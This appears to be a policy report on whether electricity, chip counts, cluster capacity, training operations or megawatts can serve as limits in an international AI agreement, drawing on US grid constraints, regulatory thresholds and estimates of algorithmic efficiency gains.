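The grid still served most US data centers in June 2026. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that data centers with more than 40 gigawatts of demand could rely on their own power by 2028, and that such sites would make up over half of each year's new capacity.

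Speed is worth more to these companies than cheap electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt US data center worth about $10 billion over its lifetime:

| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | About $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |

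A company could therefore pay double for electricity and still make more money if it opened a year sooner. The model assumes that customers will buy the computing at close to current prices, which would bring in nearly $200 million a month at first. If demand fell, a delay would cost much less and expensive generators would be harder to justify. But on-site power isn't always expensive. JLL reports that projects in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that combine renewable energy with private power lines can cut electricity costs by 40 percent compared with the grid.

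Data centers can also connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is most strained. Epoch AI describes agreements under which a data center sharply reduces its demand for 1 to 5 percent of the time, or roughly 90 to 440 hours a year, in return for power that the utility could not otherwise promise. A battery or backup generator can keep the computers running during those hours. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* reports on a Duke University study which argues that the existing US system could already power very large additions of data centers. This is plausible because utilities size the grid for peak demand, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time.

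Developers can also spread one training run across several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains how, in each training step, the data centers can each process part of a batch of data and combine their results before updating the model's weights. Epoch AI outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A power shortage in one region therefore wouldn't necessarily limit the size of a training run.

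Building abroad is another option. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. But the Emirates would fall from first to fourth if war in the region delayed projects there by 18 months.

### Does power limit growth in the United States?

Analysts disagree about how much electricity limits AI computing. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats it as the tightest constraint on American computing. Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and warned that the energy system wasn't equipped for such growth, after two decades in which demand rose by less than 1 percent a year on average. In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

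Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months. At these rates, power grows to about 2.3 times and computing to 3.3 times its previous level in a year, so each megawatt supports roughly 40 percent more computing than the year before. That matches Epoch AI's separate estimate of how fast AI hardware becomes more efficient. A company with a fixed power supply could therefore keep adding computing capacity by replacing old chips, though more slowly than it does now.

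Over the next few years, some regions may run short of generation as well as grid connections. According to Works in Progress, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. PJM, the largest US grid operator, failed in 2025 to buy enough future capacity for its projected demand. Its long-term forecast is for peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 of them. Flexible data centers can help if the shortage lasts a few hours on hot days, but a shortage that lasts for much of the year would require new power plants.

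### The Texas pause

Governments can also lengthen the wait, as Texas did in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking to connect to the state's grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped approving power for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, so even a finished site could be delayed.

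On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT finished the audit. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) also describes demands that data centers pay for all the grid equipment they need and report their water use. The agency issues the air pollution permits that large gas turbines generally need, so for eight weeks Texas restricted both grid connections and gas turbines, the most common way to do without a connection.

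The agency resumed issuing permits by 16 November, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data center. But National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT has until 10 December to report on which projects remain eligible and how they affect communities, and the utility commission plans to discuss the findings on 17 December. The pause could return in a stricter form. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers agree on tougher rules.

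### Federal rules for large users

The federal government is trying to shorten the wait. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees, which do not include ERCOT, to justify or reform their rules for large users. FERC asked them to speed up studies, shield other customers from upgrade costs, and offer new services for users that can reduce their demand. It left retail electricity rates and the siting of power plants to the states. The orders did not change any operator's rules by themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out.

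PJM had proposed to cut power at times to large users that didn't bring matching new generation. In October, FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

By 1 December all six operators had filed new proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). PJM would let some users connect before the grid upgrades are complete if they can cut demand within five minutes of an order. A user that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid in the central United States, would offer similar temporary service for up to seven years. New England's operator would require users that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply.

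PJM also wants to study new power plants and large users together in a single 12-month process. It claims in its filing that this should be twice as fast as the current process. But The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM expects to accept the first applications only in late November 2027. The first results would therefore come in late 2028 at the earliest, almost two and a half years after FERC's orders, and the utilities would then still have to build the upgrades.

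### Slow equipment and changeable rules

Some of the wait for power comes from limited supplies of equipment. A buyer can pay to move up the queue for a heavy-duty turbine, but total supply grows only when manufacturers expand, and the same is true of large transformers. The time taken by studies, applications and approvals depends more on rules, which governments can change, although PJM's timetable shows that even a faster procedure takes years to introduce.

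For an international rule, how quickly the wait for power can change is a bigger problem than how long it is. In the busiest US markets, the wait roughly tripled between 2022 and 2026, mainly because demand rose. If AI spending fell, it could shrink just as quickly, so negotiators could not count on a four-year wait still existing when their treaty took effect.

Limited electricity also wouldn't stop a single determined violator. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws a little over 125 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking, which is far less than Google's planned fuel cells in Wyoming would supply. A government could give such a site priority on its grid or divert power from a factory. Electricity is a more serious obstacle to a country that wants tens of gigawatts, especially if its grid is the size of Britain's.

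Power supply may be more useful as a tool for inspectors than as a limit. PJM's proposal includes a registry of every site that uses 50 megawatts or more, and Texas is considering a standard contract that would let the state audit large users. An inspectorate could use such records to find data centers, but it would miss sites that never connect to the grid, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect those to multiply.

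Their forecast for 2028 is also a good test of how far companies can avoid waiting for the grid by buying their own generation. If the gigawatts that Microsoft and others ordered in 2026 are running by then, rich buyers will have cut the wait for power to about two years. If turbine deliveries slip into the 2030s, companies will just be waiting for turbines rather than a grid connection.

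## What should a rule count: chips, clusters, operations or megawatts?

PJM's proposed registry of large electricity users would sort sites by megawatts. AI rules have mostly used other measures: the number of chips, the speed of a cluster, or the operations in a training run. A rule based on one measure can cover a data center that a rule based on another would miss, and some limits go out of date much faster than others.

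### Counting chips

Inspectors can count chips by walking through a building with a list. Under MIRI's draft agreement, each government would register its larger clusters within 120 days, listing the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as working until its owner destroyed it under supervision.

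A limit on the number of chips would work less well than a register. It would need a definition of an AI chip, and Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Newer chips are also faster, so an owner who replaced 16 H100s with 16 of Google's TPUv7 chips would more than double their computing capacity without exceeding a 16-chip limit.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, limited warships by displacement, the weight of the water they push aside. A plain count would have treated a small warship and a large one alike. Counting chips in H100-equivalents solves the same problem by accounting for their speed.

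### Which operations to count

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) and about twice as many 8-bit operations. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, while Scher and colleagues use either 16-bit speed or a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

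TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bits per number

The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Counting both, an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it performs 1,978 trillion, and 1,978 × 8 gives the same result, so a manufacturer couldn't lower the H100's TPP by quoting its speed in a different format.

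Not every chip doubles its speed at 8 bits. Scher and colleagues would count a chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but ran no faster at 8 bits as one H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI would count it as half of one. A treaty would have to specify the counting method, or two governments could honestly report different totals for the same building.

### The cluster in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required companies and individuals to report large computing clusters to the US government. They had to give each cluster's location and total computing power. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster had to meet three conditions until the Commerce Department wrote a definition of its own:

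- Its machines were in a single data center.
- Data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, either directly or through other machines.
- It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

At 990 TFLOP/s per chip, rounding the H100's speed slightly, the capacity condition works out as follows:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a number format. If 8-bit operations counted, about 50,500 H100s would have reached the threshold. Huawei's Horinger site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. If the order had applied there and Huawei's chips, like the H100, ran twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, the site would have been about 20 percent below the threshold at 16 bits and 60 percent above it at 8.

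The theoretical maximum is easy to check because it depends only on the number of chips and their specifications, not on how heavily the chips are used. Outsiders can also estimate capacity roughly from a site's cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does, but they would need building plans or site access to check the networking.

The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the capacity threshold would reach that total in about 23 days at 50 percent utilization. A cluster half as large would take about 46 days. Nobody would have had to report that cluster, although the developer would still have had to report the model. The cluster rule alone would therefore have missed some sites that could train the most advanced models of the time.

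SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same capacity and networking figures. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the bill dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center.

The first Colossus site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents less than a year after Biden signed the order. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 15 times as many. As the industry grows, a fixed reporting threshold covers more sites every year, which adds paperwork but does not necessarily reduce oversight.

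### The 16-chip cluster in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft sets its limit thousands of times lower because it is meant to prevent training runs, not just to inform a government about large clusters. It covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Two standard eight-H100 servers would exactly meet the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it.

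| | Executive Order 14110 | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's duty | Report the cluster | Keep it in a monitored facility |
| Capacity | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 15,824 TFLOP/s (1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second) |
| Number of H100s | About 101,000 | More than 16 |
| Connection | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | Same location, over 25 gigabits per second between machines, or joint work on a task |
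| Power for the H100s, before cooling | About 126 megawatts | About 20 kilowatts |
| Time to perform 10²⁴ operations at 50 percent utilization and 16 bits | Under 6 hours | About 4 years |

An earlier draft gave the capacity as 15,840 TFLOP/s because it rounded the H100's speed up to 990 TFLOP/s. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than the limit of 25 gigabits per second, so ordinary users would be unlikely to exceed it by accident.

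The four years in the last row follow from the capacity limit:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

The same cluster needs two years at the H100's doubled 8-bit rate. This shorter time applies to the treaty because the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the same figure, 730 days, and adds that such an unusually long run might be detected. The cluster would reach 10²² operations, the level above which training needs approval, in only about a week.

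Better chips would make a cluster at the limit cheaper but would not shorten these times, because the limit is on the cluster's total speed. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. If the computation a dollar buys kept doubling every two to two and a half years, the same capacity would cost about $16,000 to $31,000 in 2035. Many small companies and some hobbyists could then need a monitored facility, and governments would face pressure to raise the limit, even though better algorithms would be a reason to lower it.

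The limit is already so low that it is hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI accepts that 16 H100s are probably too few for reliable monitoring. Governments could start with clusters above 100,000 and lower the threshold in stages, but this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

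A developer can get around any limit on cluster size by splitting work across smaller clusters, so MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes an additional limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

### Counting operations

A limit on operations (FLOP) more directly targets what a treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably measure that until after training, when it may be too late. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Cost also rises with the number of operations. MIRI puts a run of 10²⁴ operations at around a million dollars. Harned cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimates $7–10 million for 10²⁵ and $70–100 million for 10²⁶.

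A treaty has to say which operations belong to a training run. Scher and colleagues include the initial training, later fine-tuning, and large searches for better settings if these change the model's weights. They set a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could still limit how far people changed those models, even though they could not take them back.

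A rule that counts training operations is harder to apply to systems that combine several models. Harned describes researchers who combined six freely available language models and outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, on one test. Each had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Harned finds it unclear how existing thresholds would apply to the combination. A rule could add up the training operations of all six, but it would then also cover a company that merely let customers choose among several models.

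The threshold can also vary with a model's purpose. Executive Order 14110 lowered the reporting threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. MIRI's draft allows exceptions that loosen the limit, such as for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These adjustments match the limit more closely to the risk, but inspectors then have to check what the model is for as well as how much computation it used.

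Operations are the hardest of these units to check from outside. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² operations would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operation count. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the site, and both countries would have to approve the run in writing. Without such access, outsiders depend on what the company publishes. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some well-known models.

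Scher and colleagues compare their limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Both are numerical caps, but a fixed cap on operations limits AI capabilities less over time. A 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy now as it did in 1974, while developers can train a better model with 10²⁴ operations nearly every year.

### Power thresholds in existing law

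Laws that count kilowatts or megawatts mostly deal with energy use or grid stability, not AI. The table converts some of their thresholds into H100s, using an assumed 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling. For thresholds that apply to a whole site, the assumed total is 1.3 times as high.

| Rule | Threshold | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting for data centers | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | 400 |
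| US Energy Department proposal, October 2025 | More than 20 megawatts | 12,000 |
| FERC's orders, June 2026 | 50 megawatts | 31,000 |
| Texas rules for large users | 75 megawatts | 46,000 |
| White House permitting order, July 2025 | More than 100 megawatts for AI | 62,000 |

The EU threshold comes from the bloc's energy efficiency law, which requires operators to report energy data every year. The Texas figure appears in Senate Bill 6, the state's 2025 law on large electricity users, and in the state's 2026 pause on approvals. The H100 counts are slightly too high because storage and networking also need power.

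FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* describes the Energy Department's proposal, which set a 20-megawatt threshold and covered factories as well as data centers. Less than eight months later, FERC chose 50 megawatts. Wilson and Li (2026) explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that FERC adopted a definition the Southwest Power Pool already used. Nothing about AI chips explains the change.

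FERC's definition also leaves out many sites that an AI inspectorate would want to know about. According to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*, it covers only new commercial or industrial customers that connect a single site to lines above 69 kilovolts. It excludes data centers that share a connection with a power plant, which FERC treats separately. Each regional operator can propose a different definition. Holland & Knight found no single national approach in the operators' filings, so a negotiator could not rely on one megawatt figure even within the United States.

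All these thresholds are too high to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations. At 50 percent utilization, a site with 31,000 H100s could perform that many in about 18 hours, and one with 400 in about two months. Even the EU's threshold, the lowest, is about 25 times the power of MIRI's 16-chip cluster.

Neither Miotti's proposal nor MIRI's draft sets its limit in megawatts. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring among several ways to find chips, along with sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. Power monitoring works for this because a rough figure is enough to decide which buildings to visit.

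### Why a megawatt limit admits more computing over time

Suppose a treaty limited a country's AI data centers to one gigawatt. If their owners replaced Nvidia's A100 chips from 2020 with B200s from 2024, they would get about three times the computing from the same power, an average gain of 32 percent a year. Epoch AI's figures for the largest sites imply a faster gain of about 40 percent a year.

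| After the limit takes effect | Computing per megawatt at 32 percent a year | At 40 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| 4 years | 3 | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 16 | 29 |

These figures assume that owners keep replacing all their chips with the latest ones. To hold computing capacity constant, governments would have to lower the limit by 24 to 29 percent every year. A company would then have to switch off part of a data center it had built legally, or replace its chips just to keep its existing capacity.

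Equal megawatt limits would not give countries equal computing capacity. Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so China would start with less capacity than the United States, but it could gain more by improving its chips.

### Why power cannot identify AI

An electricity meter records how much power a building uses, not what the building uses it for. A steelworks or a cryptocurrency mine can draw as much as an AI data center. Even in a building full of AI chips, a power reading does not show how many operations a model's training has taken so far.

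Lawmakers can also make a rule depend on a site's purpose. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work such as training or running models. That order makes permits easier to get, so a company has a reason to declare that its site is for AI. Under a treaty that restricted AI, the company would have a reason to deny it, and inspectors would have to look inside the site to check.

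A megawatt rule must also specify whether it means the power a site can draw or the power it uses, since a 100-megawatt site might use only 60. Satellite images help to estimate capacity, but measuring use requires meter readings, which the local utility may not have if the site generates its own electricity.

### The units compared

A treaty can use different units for different purposes. MIRI's draft uses chip counts for its registers, cluster size to decide what needs monitoring, operations for the prohibition, and power to help find undeclared sites. The table compares the units against the three tests for a physical anchor.

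| Unit | Does it change slowly? | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it track what AI can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | No. Production is growing fast, and each new generation does more per chip. | Only with access to buildings or sales records | Poorly, unless the rule adjusts for each chip's speed |
| Cluster capacity (FLOP/s) | No. The largest clusters grow quickly, and a cluster of any given speed gets cheaper. | Yes for the largest sites, but hardly at all below about 100 H100s | Fairly well for the leading models, but it doesn't limit how long a run lasts |
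| Training operations (FLOP) | No. The largest runs keep growing, and better methods get more from each operation. | Not without the developer's records or access to its chips | Best of the four for new leading models, less well for a fixed ability |
| Megawatts | More slowly than computing capacity, but each megawatt supports about 30 to 40 percent more computing every year | Yes for large sites, from satellite images and grid records | Poorly, because other industries use power too and chips differ in efficiency |

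## How fast does algorithmic efficiency lower the hardware needed?

The faster better methods reduce the computation that a given ability needs, the sooner a fixed limit on training operations or cluster size stops being useful. Most estimates put this reduction at about 3 to 60 times a year. At 3 times a year, an ability that takes 100,000 H100s today would take only 16 in about eight years. At 60 times a year, the same drop would take about two years, roughly half the time it takes to build and fill a leading-edge fab.

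### What the estimates measure

Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. It would then no longer exceed the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, although it would be just as capable.

Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, but some of it comes from better training data. For that reason, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in Epoch AI's review of the estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

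MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, separates two quantities that people often confuse. Catch-up progress is how quickly the computation needed for an ability falls after someone first reaches it. Researchers can measure this from release dates, test scores and estimates of training computation. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve through better methods alone. This is harder to measure, because nobody knows how well a huge model trained with the methods of ten years ago would have worked.

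A rule meant to keep a dangerous ability off small, hidden clusters depends on how fast the hardware needed for that ability falls, while one meant to stop the best models from improving depends on progress at the frontier.

### How researchers estimated the rate

The often-quoted figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from:

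error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data. The other letters are constants. To account for better methods, the effective values of N and D are assumed to grow exponentially with time, as if a model from a later year had more weights and more training data than it really had.

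According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they applied this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. The computation needed for image recognition fell at a similar pace, halving about every nine months.

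The formula assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate much lower or higher. The estimate also leaves out post-training, which is additional training for skills such as reasoning through a problem before answering. It therefore describes the years up to 2023 better than the present.

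Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, a method that Epoch AI also uses for its Capabilities Index. They then assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods. They had enough data for only three families of four models each, all from Meta's Llama series, and got an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by this factor each year:

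e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which model family k comes from. It is a factor of 4 a year with Llama 2 and a factor of 20 with Llama 3.1. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the earlier families.

Scher measured catch-up more directly. For each of a dozen scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he found the models that reached the score with less computation than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median line shows the computation needed to reach a score falling by a factor of 16 each year. A weighted average that favors the lines Scher trusts most gives a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

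The efficiency gains implied by individual trend lines range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of computation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week later. It scored similarly and is estimated to have used much less computation. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3 and another large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average drops to 44 times a year, but the median stays at 16.

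Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba also suggest a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the computation and scored higher. At that pace, the computation needed would fall fortyfold in a year.

A critic who discussed *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* with Scher thought his method exaggerated the rate, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and reasoning models get better scores partly by using more computation for each answer. Yet when Scher predicted that the computation needed for one score would fall twentyfold in the year to September 2026, the critic predicted a thirteenfold fall. They disagreed more about the method than about whether 3 times a year was too low.

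Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the computation needed for a modest score on a broad test fell by a factor of 50, or about 7 per year if the decline took about two years. Including small developers raised the factor to almost 8,000, or about 90 per year on the same assumption. The estimate depends heavily on which models are included, which is a reason to distrust any single figure.

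Ho's own guess is that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, improves 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Scher expects 20, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. A rate of about 10 to 20 times a year therefore seems more plausible than 3 for catch-up in the next year or two, but 3 can't be ruled out.

### Do small clusters get the same gains?

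Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small language models. Its ablation experiments changed or removed one improvement at a time and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach the same error.

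Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, the tested improvements made a small modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017. Multiplying their individual gains gives 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlap.

The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to transformers, the design behind today's models. The advantage of transformers grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, they were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

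Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to about 10²² FLOP, roughly the scale of notable models in 2023, and added an estimate for a better balance between model size and data:

352 (transformers) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (other improvements) ≈ 3,400

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023 more exactly at 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain of 22,000 times over the same period. For small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20 times over a decade, less than the 32 times they attribute to better hardware.

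These experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 requires extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and post-training.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested data as well in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models with different combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. With both, efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is lower than other estimates, including the small scale, the easy benchmarks and the lack of synthetic (model-generated) data.

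A violator of a rule on small clusters could run sixteen H100s for two months at 50 percent utilization and perform about 4 × 10²² FLOP. This is far more than any of these experiments used and more than the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their results, so the violator could already benefit greatly from transformers. But if the next major improvement only helps in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would do little for that violator.

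### From 100,000 chips to 16

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times the computing capacity of the 16 H100s that MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities. If training takes the same time on both, the ability becomes possible on 16 chips after this many years:

years = ln(6,250) ÷ ln(yearly fall in required computation)

The table also shows how long it would take before 10²² FLOP, which MIRI would allow without approval, could achieve what requires 10²⁴ FLOP today.

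| Estimate | Yearly fall | Years from 100,000 H100s to 16 | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 times | 19.4 | 10.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Ho's guess, including post-training | 10 times | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2.1 | 1.1 |

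A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a company could decide to build a fab today and run it at full output for three years before 16 chips were enough. At 6-fold a year, 16 chips would be enough at about the time the fab reached full output. At 16-fold or more, the cluster limit would fail before then. Slow construction would then do little to protect the limit, because a violator would not need a new fab.

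The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is less plausible at higher rates. If efficiency improved 60-fold each year, the required computation would fall by a factor of 13 million in four years. Ho doubts that design changes between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart, could produce even a millionfold gain. High rates over the past two years may partly reflect the arrival of reasoning models, a large improvement that developers can't repeat every year.

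Another assumption is that models with the same benchmark score have the same dangerous abilities. If developers have mainly become better at raising test scores, dangerous abilities will take longer to reach small clusters than the table suggests.

Assuming a fixed training time changes these estimates little. Suppose the original run took two months on 100,000 chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a violator with 16 chips would finish soonest by waiting about 6.4 years for better methods and then training for 11 months. That takes 7.3 years in total, compared with 8.1 if the violator's run must also take two months. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, a run much longer than three months would delay the result.

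A limit can also become outdated while governments are still negotiating. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect in one to two years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. If efficiency instead grows 16-fold each year, that model would match one trained with 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about half the computation used to train Grok 4.

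### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues base their argument for research limits on the lowest of the common estimates, that the required computation falls threefold a year. The size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor would then have to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. At the rate of 20 times a year that Scher later considered likely, it would reach one H100 in 11 months.

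Eventually the limit would cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want governments to ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help developers evade inspections.

They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate of a factor of 3 per year. Governments could tell from a steady decline that their limits were becoming too loose, but they might get no warning of an invention this large.

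Under MIRI's proposal, developers who need approval for a training run could use only methods on an approved list, probably those that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would treat any new method in the code as evidence of banned research. Governments would also look for such research through intelligence agencies, whistleblower programs and interviews with the people able to do it, of whom there are probably only thousands or tens of thousands.

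The list would not help with runs below 10²² FLOP, which inspectors would not see. MIRI admits that it would be gambling that secret research never makes 10²² FLOP enough for superintelligence.

Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments might also keep inspectors out of classified research programs, and even a government with no secret AI project would need a way to prove that it has none. But Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, while a government could at least try to recover hidden chips, so governments that want research limits have a reason to introduce them early.

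Such limits are harder to draw because data is important. A ban on new model designs would still allow much of the progress that Patel and Han measured, which came from selecting better text from the web. MIRI expects its agreement to limit improvements in data "to some extent". But many companies clean and filter data for ordinary products, so inspectors would struggle to tell which work was meant to improve general-purpose AI.

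### Better methods also help the largest developers

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that greater efficiency gives small developers access to existing abilities and also lets the developers with the most hardware train better models than before.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in computation for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If methods also become 3 times as efficient each year, the largest developers can do what would have taken 15 times the previous year's computation with the old methods. A developer limited to 16 chips gains only the factor of 3, so it falls further behind the leaders even as it catches up with today's models.

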